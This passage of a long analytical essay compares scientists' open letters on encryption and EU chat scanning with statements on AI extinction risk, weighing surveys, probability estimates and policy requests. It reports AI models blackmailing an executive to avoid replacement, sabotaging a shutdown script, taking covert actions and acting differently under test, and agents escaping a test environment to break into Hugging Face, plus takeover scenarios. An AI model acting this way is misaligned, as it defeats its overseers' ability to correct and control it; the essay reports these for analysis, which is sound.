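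Apple replied that a second check on its servers, using a different hash function, would catch the fakes. This would make an attack harder, but Abelson and colleagues were sceptical, because a change that confuses one perceptual hash function is likely to confuse others, and researchers had already trained programs to evade several classifiers at once.

A collision alone would probably not get anyone convicted, since an employee who opened the picture would see that it was harmless. Someone could still send out thousands of such pictures to overwhelm the reviewers, who would then be looking at innocent people's files. The episode is better evidence about the risk of relying on secrecy than about accidental error. A scanner on millions of phones will not stay safe for long if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works.

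### False alarms and rare crimes

The share of alarms that are accidental errors depends heavily on how rare the illegal material is. Suppose a service carries 1 billion items a day and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are illegal. A scanner that detects 90 percent of the illegal items finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent items, it raises about 1 million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct. If it wrongly flags only one innocent item per billion, it raises 900 correct alarms a day and about one false one.

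| Innocent items wrongly flagged | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 900 | 50 million | 0.002 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 900 | 1 million | 0.09 percent |
| 1 in a million | 900 | 1,000 | 47 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 900 | 1 | 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 50 billion | 900 | 1 every 50 days | Nearly all |

The assumption of one in a million is realistic. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft reported that its tools had identified about 26,000 abuse items among the 9.6 billion items it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 in a million. The true share must be somewhat higher, because the tools miss some material.

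The bottom rows of the table describe tools that match known images. The Commission puts PhotoDNA's false alarm rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing that an expert witness described to the US Congress in 2019. Today's classifiers cannot achieve the performance in the middle rows. For new images, the Commission cites Thorn, a nonprofit that sells detection software. Thorn says its classifier can reach "99% precision", which the Commission takes to mean a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

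Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so unlike the false alarm rate, it depends on how common the illegal material is. If the classifier detects 90 percent of abuse images and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, both figures can be true only if about one item in ten in the test was illegal. In a stream where one item in a million is illegal, a classifier with the same detection and false alarm rates would have a precision of 0.09 percent.

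The Commission also collected error rates from companies that scan voluntarily. The error rate here is the share of alarms or decisions that turned out to be wrong.

| Company | What the company scanned for | How it counted errors | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Known images | Alarms that human reviewers rejected | 1.14 percent | 0.54 percent |
| Meta | Images and videos, all tools combined | Items restored after appeal | 0.32 percent | 0.12 percent |
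| Yubo | New images and grooming | Alarms on which moderators took no action | 20 percent | 13 percent |

Google's figures come from fewer than 2,000 alarms a year, but they agree with the arithmetic, since almost every match was correct. Some errors may come from wrong entries on the list, which would flag the same innocent picture repeatedly. Meta's figures are a minimum because they leave out people who never appealed. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

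Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, gets much better results than one would expect of a classifier from the table above. One likely reason is that grooming is far more common on an app where strangers meet young people than in private messages generally. Yubo's results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the same kind of tool scanned every chat in Europe.

Vera Wilde made a more radical objection to scanning for new material in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026). Engineers can test a matching tool because they know which images are on the list. No such list exists for material nobody has seen, so in Wilde's view nobody can establish the error rate even in principle. This is convincing for missed images, since counting them would mean reading the private messages that the scanner had not flagged, but less so for false alarms,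 which reviewers can count as they reject them, as Yubo's moderators did. Wilde also reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested classifiers on seized material and found false alarm rates of 5 to 7 percent. They had tuned the tools to miss as little as possible, so a messaging company would choose a setting that raises fewer false alarms but misses more abuse.

### The case for matching known images

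Child-protection groups cite the low error rate for known images, but they also argue that each new copy of an abuse picture harms the child again and that a match can lead the police to someone who is abusing children now. The Commission concluded that thousands of children had been identified during the reporting period and that companies had removed millions of images and videos from circulation.

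Encryption is already reducing the number of abuse reports. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose slightly. NCMEC attributes part of a similar worldwide fall to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Scanning on the phone is one of the few ways to restore those reports without giving anyone the encryption keys. Supporters of scanning can also be modest in their demands. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), published two days before a temporary EU law on voluntary scanning expired, asked for a permanent law that enables companies to detect abuse voluntarily.

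The evidence that reports lead to rescued children is thin, mainly because governments keep poor records of the outcomes. Germany listed 19,344 child victims in 2024, but that number includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children whom police had identified through NCMEC reports, and found 6 in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports. The European Commission called the data insufficient to settle whether voluntary scanning is proportionate, though it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. It also rejected any numerical test based on children rescued, because of how much harm abuse does to each child.

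The scientists' case against matching known images is therefore mostly about deliberate attacks, evasion and repurposing, and much less about accidental false alarms. But the published accuracy figures are hard to check, because independent researchers cannot use the real list of fingerprints. Wilde notes that another widely quoted figure for such tools, one false alarm in a trillion, has no published method behind it.

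### The scientists' letters, 2023 to 2026

The scientists' letters on the CSA Regulation applied these arguments to a proposed law that kept changing. The first letter, dated 4 July 2023, answered the Commission's original proposal, which covered known images, new images and grooming. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), two of the security researchers behind the letter, reported that it had more than 450 signatories within two weeks. In Euronews (2023), the scientists wrote that the proposal had "deep technical flaws that cannot be solved" and warned that offenders would move to other platforms.

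The child-protection coalition ECLAG (2023) replied that misuse would be virtually impossible because detection would start only after a risk assessment, several checks and a court order. Those safeguards are a reasonable answer to the fear of casual misuse. But an order could cover a whole service, and its innocent users would then face the same false alarm rate as they would if no court approval were required.

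The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, then took up the text, and its rotating presidency produced a series of compromises. The scientists wrote in May 2024, during Belgium's presidency, and again that September, in response to a new draft dated August 2024. CEPIS, an association of computing societies, reported in *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU’s Proposed Child Sexual Abuse* that they acknowledged some concessions but still considered the law disproportionate and ineffective because it would require client-side scanning on encrypted apps.

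The July 2025 draft dropped text and audio, limiting scanning to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. This removed the search for grooming in conversations, but companies would still need a classifier to detect new abuse images. In their September 2025 letter, the scientists welcomed faster reporting and voluntary notifications. According to Heise's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*, they recommended education, better-trained reporting offices and targeted searches as alternatives to scanning.

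The security researcher Alec Muffett reproduced the letter's central claim, that no filter could find known and new material accurately enough on services of that size. The claim is well supported for new images. For known images it is stronger than the Commission's figures justify, unless "accuracy" includes the altered copies that a scanner misses. The signatories also made an argument that does not depend on accuracy. *'Danger to Democracy'*, by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, quotes their view that detection on the device "inherently undermines" end-to-end encryption, whatever the technical design.

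After the Council removed mandatory scanning that autumn, 18 academics warned in a shorter letter in November 2025 that the remaining text still carried "high risks to society without clear benefits for children", as Patrick Breyer reported.

By December 2026, a new Council draft proposed making permanent a temporary exemption that lets companies use their own servers to scan messages that lack end-to-end encryption. The draft left unclear whether encrypted services could also be included. Arguments about encryption no longer covered the whole proposal, so *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* put more weight on the reliability of matching itself. It cited recent research, including work on PhotoDNA, as evidence that all widely deployed perceptual hash functions are less precise and secure than their makers had claimed, and warned that attackers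 could use them to falsely accuse hundreds of thousands of people.

They wrote that nobody could yet build a reliable system for detecting new images or grooming with error rates below a few percent. This claim and Thorn's 0.1 percent false alarm rate may both be correct, because a company can reach almost any false alarm rate by raising the threshold and missing more abuse. The Commission's report does not give the share of abuse that Thorn's classifier misses at that setting.

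Limiting scanning to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, as the signatories asked, would also make a larger share of alarms correct. Suppose police scan 1 million items from suspects and one in a hundred is illegal. The classifier that was nearly useless on a whole service, with 90 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms, would produce 9,000 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Abelson and colleagues had favoured the same limit in 2021, provided that police installed the scanner only after a court order. A scanner already present on every phone would still give attackers something to exploit, even if it stayed inactive until a warrant was issued.

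## What the AI risk statements claim and the evidence for it

Cryptographers who criticise an encryption scheme can usually point to a design, or at least a list of requirements. The AI statements concern systems that nobody has built yet, so their signatories could not point to a flaw in them. They relied on an argument about how such systems would behave, the estimates of people who work in the field, and later on the behaviour of existing models.

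### What the three statements assert

The pause letter of March 2023 is the most detailed of the three. Its signatories wrote that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They posed questions about the dangers of propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, and called for shared safety rules that would make the systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

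The letter contains little reasoning for these claims. As evidence of the risks, the Future of Life Institute attached a note listing twelve books and papers, which support quite different concerns. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is about the biases and environmental costs of language models, while Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about machines more intelligent than humans, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. The letter also gives no reason why GPT-4 is the right threshold or why six months would be long enough to write the safety rules.

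In the single-sentence declaration of May 2023, the signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They gave no probability, date or mechanism. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described some mechanisms in an email to a news site, one of which was that people might use AI to create deadly bioweapons. Someone could therefore have signed because they feared terrorists, without believing that AI would ever escape human control. Someone who thought extinction unlikely could also have signed, since even a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second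 World War.

*Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published in October, demands a prohibition. In its short preamble, the organisers wrote that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and they listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and "potential human extinction". The companies' aim is public knowledge, but the organisers gave no arguments for the concerns. The signatories asked for a ban instead of a pause, yet they gave fewer reasons than in 2023.

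Like the 25 points in *Keys Under Doormats*, the statement puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. But its signatories did not say which scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe, or how anyone would recognise a dangerous system before it was built.

### The argument for extinction

None of the three statements contains the full argument that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Supporters of the argument have made it elsewhere, and it has four main premises.

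**AI will become more capable than people.** It would have to surpass them in the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and hacking. One route is recursive self-improvement. The main objection is that current methods may stop improving before then. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level ability. The question covered only scaling, so developers could still succeed with other methods even if the respondents are right. The objection has also weakened as AI has improved. More than a thousand company employees endorsed the view in *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading developers could be close to automating AI research.

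**Training does not reliably determine a system's goals.** Developers adjust a model until its outputs score well rather than writing goals into it, and many different internal goals could produce the same scores. Two models that behave identically in training might therefore act differently in situations that training didn't cover. Critics reply that today's models learn from human writing and human ratings and mostly do what people ask, and that developers can train away the faults they find. That reply is weaker for faults that appear only when nobody is testing the model.

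**Competition prevents developers from taking enough care.** Peter Slattery of MIT told the University of Queensland (2026) that labs and governments have limited incentives to slow down or invest sufficiently in safety. The Trump administration has used the same reasoning to argue against a pause, saying the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, accused the companies of overplaying the coordination problem when they could simply slow down, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from September 2026.

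**Losing control of AI would end in extinction.** A system would not need to hate people to kill them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's point that people are made of useful resources and depend on many more. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, made a similar point before the company was widely known, writing that an AI pursuing some other goal might wipe people out without caring about them either way. This could happen suddenly, or gradually as institutions came to depend less on people, as an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) described. The step from losing control to extinction is the largest jump in the argument, because even a disaster that killed millions would leave billions of people who could respond.

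The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step of a longer version of this argument in a report that the pause letter cites. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can afford to build AI with advanced skills that plans strategically | 65 percent |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80 percent |
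| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40 percent |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65 percent |
| The problem grows until people have permanently lost nearly all power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Someone who put every step at 90 percent would get 53 percent, and someone who put every step at 50 percent would get 1.6 percent. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore lead to very large disagreements about the result, and it is hard to tell from an expert's final number which steps that expert disagrees with the others about.

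### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

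The wording affected the answers. When the researchers asked another group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median rose to 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The forecast dates were also inconsistent. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines automating every occupation until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap and warned that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

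Critics objected to the survey questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that the questions were framed from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argued that asking researchers for a probability hides how uncertain they are. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 people who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation.

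These results are more compatible with the 2023 survey than they seem. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which already exists. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent. Their survey is better evidence that extinction is not researchers' main concern than that they consider it impossible. Only about 5 percent of the people they invited completed it, all before AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, became widespread.

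There is no direct update of the 2023 figure. AI Impacts, which ran that survey, repeated it in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 answers for comparison. The models' estimates are not independent evidence, since the models learned from human writing that includes coverage of these surveys.

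The most recent panel with medians considered a different disaster, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years of its start. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the likelihood of this catastrophe separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

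| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| By 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| By 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

These are medians. Killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone, so the same experts would presumably give lower figures for extinction. The 2023 question also counted permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, so the two surveys can't show whether researchers have become more worried.

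For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers in Australia and the United States surveyed 272 experts anonymously in three rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk to have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts chose their top three concerns, 27 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

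In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favour this out of concern about extinction, cyberattacks or unemployment, so the result is weak evidence about how likely any one of them is.

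### Individual estimates

Public debate in 2026 focused less on surveys than on individuals' estimates, which researchers call p(doom). In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all* that Irving gave about 50 percent without a time limit, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

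One person's figure can vary between sources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, at 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10 to 20 percent. Writers also drop the conditions attached to a figure when they repeat it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay arguing that these numbers lack supporting data, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restated it as a forecast for 2030, which shortens the period by about six years.

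Shendruk is right that the estimates are not based on a record of past extinctions by AI, the way car insurance prices are based on accident records. They still have meaning, because a probability can express how convincing someone finds an argument. A person who rejects Hubinger's 10 percent still needs some view of the risk, even if it is close to zero. But a precise-looking figure adds no evidence beyond the reasons for it.

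### Misaligned behaviour in laboratory tests

Experiments can test the premise that training does not reliably fix a model's goals. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. About 20 percent of the time, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Training on one narrow task therefore changed the model's behaviour much more broadly than the researchers intended, and the change depended on details that a developer could easily overlook.

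Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in June 2025. Each model managed email for a fictional firm, and the messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs in one version of the test. The scenario was artificial and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. In another version, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs where it treated the situation as a test. This suggests that a model may behave better when a situation looks like a test.

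Other alarming results had simpler explanations. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test on two other models, which stopped resisting when told clearly that the shutdown instruction took priority over the task. In those models, at least, conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation. Nanda still puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more.

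Developers can reduce such behaviour through training. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported that they had taught o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

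### The Hugging Face break-in

Evidence from outside the laboratory came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can penetrate a real company's defences and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. It is weaker evidence about the agents' goals. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task is reckless, but it may have no wish to escape or gain power. The extinction argument does not require such a wish, since its supporters expect a capable system to acquire resources for almost any purpose. Still, a single theft of access falls far short of showing that an AI can survive on its own and resist attempts to stop it.

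Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined that in the intermediate stage agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control. He presented this as a possibility that would require action, not as something that had occurred.

### Testing a flaw and testing a forecast

A sceptic could repeat Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip in an afternoon, without trusting Blaze or sharing his views on wiretapping. Laboratory tests on AI models are fairly close to being checkable in this way, since other researchers can often rerun them. But a model's answers vary from run to run, developers withdraw old models, and critics can dispute whether a test set in a fictional office resembles real life.

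Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction by experiment. If a forecast gives a 5 percent chance of extinction, survival would not prove it wrong, and nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened. The cryptographers also made forecasts that they could not immediately test. They warned in 1997 that stores of keys would attract thieves, but evidence took years to appear, and the cases in Greece and the United States involved telephone networks rather than stores of keys. However, the cryptographers could begin with flaws that their opponents could reproduce, and the AI signatories of 2023 had no equivalent for the systems they feared most.

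Observers can, however, check many of the intermediate claims.

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will compete with people at general tasks | Borne out for a wide and growing range of work on computers |
| Developers cannot reliably control their models | Partly borne out, by laboratory tests and the Hugging Face break-in |
| Competition keeps companies from slowing down | Largely borne out, with some exceptions |
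| AI will take over AI research | Under way, with people still directing the work |
| AI will improve itself without human direction | Not borne out so far |
| AI will permanently escape human control | Not borne out so far |
| AI will cause human extinction | Impossible to test in advance |

The evidence on competition is mixed. The labs never carried out the pause requested in the 2023 letter. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slowing down, and both companies released new models that month. But OpenAI also said it had held back a more powerful model, and it had already paused some work after the break-in. Competition evidently weakens restraint but doesn't rule it out, which supports Irving's view that companies have more choice than they admit.

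Companies have trained many systems far more powerful than GPT-4 since the pause letter, and humanity has survived. This is some evidence against the highest short-term forecasts, but almost none against the lower ones. If the risk were 10 percent per decade and spread evenly over time, the chance of surviving from March 2023 to December 2026 would be about 96 percent, close to the 100 percent expected if there were no risk. Most people who worry about extinction also expect the risk to grow as AI improves, so surviving the early years is even weaker evidence against their forecasts.

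Forecasts of smaller disasters will provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these figures imply a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031, which people can then compare with what happened.

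## What each statement asked governments to do

Cryptographers have mostly asked governments to leave things as they are. They got what they wanted whenever a plan was dropped, whether officials rejected it on its merits, it ran out of money, or it lost the minister backing it. The AI signatories have mostly asked for something new that many companies and several governments would have to build together, and they will not get it unless those governments agree.

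Suppose a new measure needs approval from five bodies, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of approving it. The measure would pass only about 33 percent of the time, so its opponents would usually win without changing anyone's mind, even though each body was likely to approve it.

In both fields, companies carry on unless a government stops them. Companies kept adding encryption to their products, as the cryptographers wanted, while officials argued about access to encrypted data. AI companies are likewise training more capable models while officials argue about AI.

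Opponents of a plan also need to agree on less. A privacy campaigner, a software exporter and a cryptographer could all oppose Clipper without agreeing on what the police should do instead. People who want to slow AI have to agree on who should slow down, by how much and until when. Rejecting a plan settles little, though, because officials can bring it back in a new form.

### Withdrawing Clipper and lifting export controls

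The January 1994 letter required action only from the Clinton administration, which could withdraw its own proposed standard. Doing so would have meant giving up a planned way to access encrypted telephone calls. Anyone could have checked whether the administration had complied, because the government publishes its standards and its agencies would have been the main early buyers. The administration approved the standard the following month anyway, but adoption was voluntary, so the critics could still get most of what they wanted if few people bought the devices.

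A broader promise never to seek access would be much harder to check, because a government could withdraw a public plan and still pursue a secret one. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) lists attempts to insert backdoors (hidden ways in) into cryptographic standards among the methods the US government later tried.

The campaign against export controls was the main case in which the cryptographers needed the government to act, because deadlock preserved the rules they opposed. The United States classed encryption products as munitions, and companies generally could not sell strong ones abroad unless they included key escrow. Still, the cryptographers were asking one government to lift its own restrictions, and software companies wanted the same change because they were losing foreign sales. The change did not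 require rival countries to agree or anyone to build an inspection system.

### The pause and the ban

The pause letter of March 2023 called first on the AI labs to pause, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. All the leading labs would have had to take part, because a lab that stopped alone would lose ground. Even with all of them taking part, OpenAI, which already had GPT-4, would have had to stop while its competitors could have kept training until they caught up.

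The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how to verify it. They also did not say how to measure whether one system was "more powerful" than another. Inspectors could have used training computing power as a rough measure, since the largest training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so regulators would have had to keep lowering the limit.

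It was also unclear how the pause would end. The labs were to use it to agree on safety rules, and some people worried about AI refused to sign because they doubted that adequate rules existed. They feared that labs would adopt weak rules, declare their systems safe and cite the signatories' apparent approval. According to Vermeer, the labs promptly ignored the request, as did many of the people who wrote or signed the letter.

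The October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence but did not specify who should enforce it. In practice, every country with companies able to build such a system would have to do so. Companies could keep selling their existing products but would have to stop pursuing superintelligence, which several of them had announced as a goal. Governments would give up any military or economic advantage they hoped to gain from it.

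Checking compliance with the ban would be harder than with a pause, because the signatories defined superintelligence by what a finished system can do. An inspector would need an earlier warning sign, such as the size of a training run or the share of a company's research that AI performs. Someone would also have to decide when the two conditions for lifting the ban had been met. Opinion polls could measure public support, but no existing body has the authority to declare that scientists broadly agree.

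| Request | Who must act | Cost to them | How to check compliance | Result of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Clipper | The Clinton administration | Loss of a planned route into encrypted calls | Published standards and government purchases | Other encryption stays on sale |
| Pause beyond GPT-4 for six months | All leading labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Six months of progress, mostly for the leader | Possibly computing power; the letter gave no method | Training continues |
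| Ban superintelligence until two conditions hold | Every country able to build it | A company goal and a possible national advantage | Warning signs that regulators have yet to define | Development continues |
| Develop tools for pacing | The US government first, then other countries | Money, staff and diplomatic effort | Whether a serious international programme exists | Nobody can slow the whole frontier if the need arises |

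### The text of "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, issued by employees of AI companies on 28 July 2026, made the most modest of the three AI requests. It began by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. It said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. It added that nobody could predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but that there was "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

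The signatories then wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with "emerging risks", tighten security and oversee AI more closely. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", building on existing work to monitor the release of new models.

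The statement therefore asked governments to prepare. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) described it on the first day as "not a call to stop". Companies would lose nothing until governments used the tools. This made the request easy to accept but also easy to satisfy in name only, since a small research grant would count as support for an international effort.

Some people still took it as a demand for an immediate slowdown. ABC11 made that mistake in its headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of three companies that their scientists had called for "a pause button", according to thezvi's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

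The signatories chose the word "pace" over "pause". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compared pacing to "flattening the curve", with development going faster when security is adequate and slower when it is not. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, and that progress would still be much faster than it was at the time.

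Other signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. The text did not specify a speed, so all three could sign it.

### Signatures by company and official endorsements

Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the 1,134 names on the first day, or 47 percent. OpenAI employees supplied 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The other 18 came from companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi noted that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

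That evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2 percent |

These figures are rough. LinkedIn's numbers depend on what people write in their profiles, and Google's signatories included staff outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's true share was lower. The other 96 percent did not necessarily disagree, as many may not have seen the statement or may have feared for their jobs. Still, the signatories were a small minority of the workforce, though they included many of its senior scientists. By mid-September *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 names, about four-fifths of them added on the first day.

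OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI might one day advance so quickly that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, and that its own research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, had also shown the need for such tools.

The endorsements meant that staff were not asking their employers for anything the employers opposed. A reader who commented on thezvi's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return as chief executive in 2023. The reader doubted that this letter would change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that credible public signals make it easier for officials to justify acting. John Schulman,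 the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but also wanted the labs to start designing ways to pace themselves before the government got involved.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. He went through the statement clause by clause and concluded that it was "still softpedaling".

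He first objected to the sentence saying that a better future was not guaranteed. By his account, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would accept a joint statement that the bridge could improve commutes but that this was not guaranteed. He also objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it presents AI as a benefit that needs some extra care.

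Soares thought a member of the public might take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of their test environments, while some signatories meant that AI might replace humanity. He thought security measures would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, and he did not see how oversight would solve the problem. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

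He did approve of some of the text. He called the passage on automated research "solid", welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, and thought the final request was decent apart from the word "pace". He was glad the statement existed, but called it "a far cry from real candor".

thezvi agreed with Soares about the danger and preferred his wording, but defended the authors' choice. The ambiguity was deliberate, and the word "stop" would have "lost a lot of signatories". The reference to existing monitoring work, which Soares read as an attempt by the companies to look in control, was in thezvi's view a pitch to the White House, which could treat the request as an extension of its own policy.

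### Strength of wording and number of signatures

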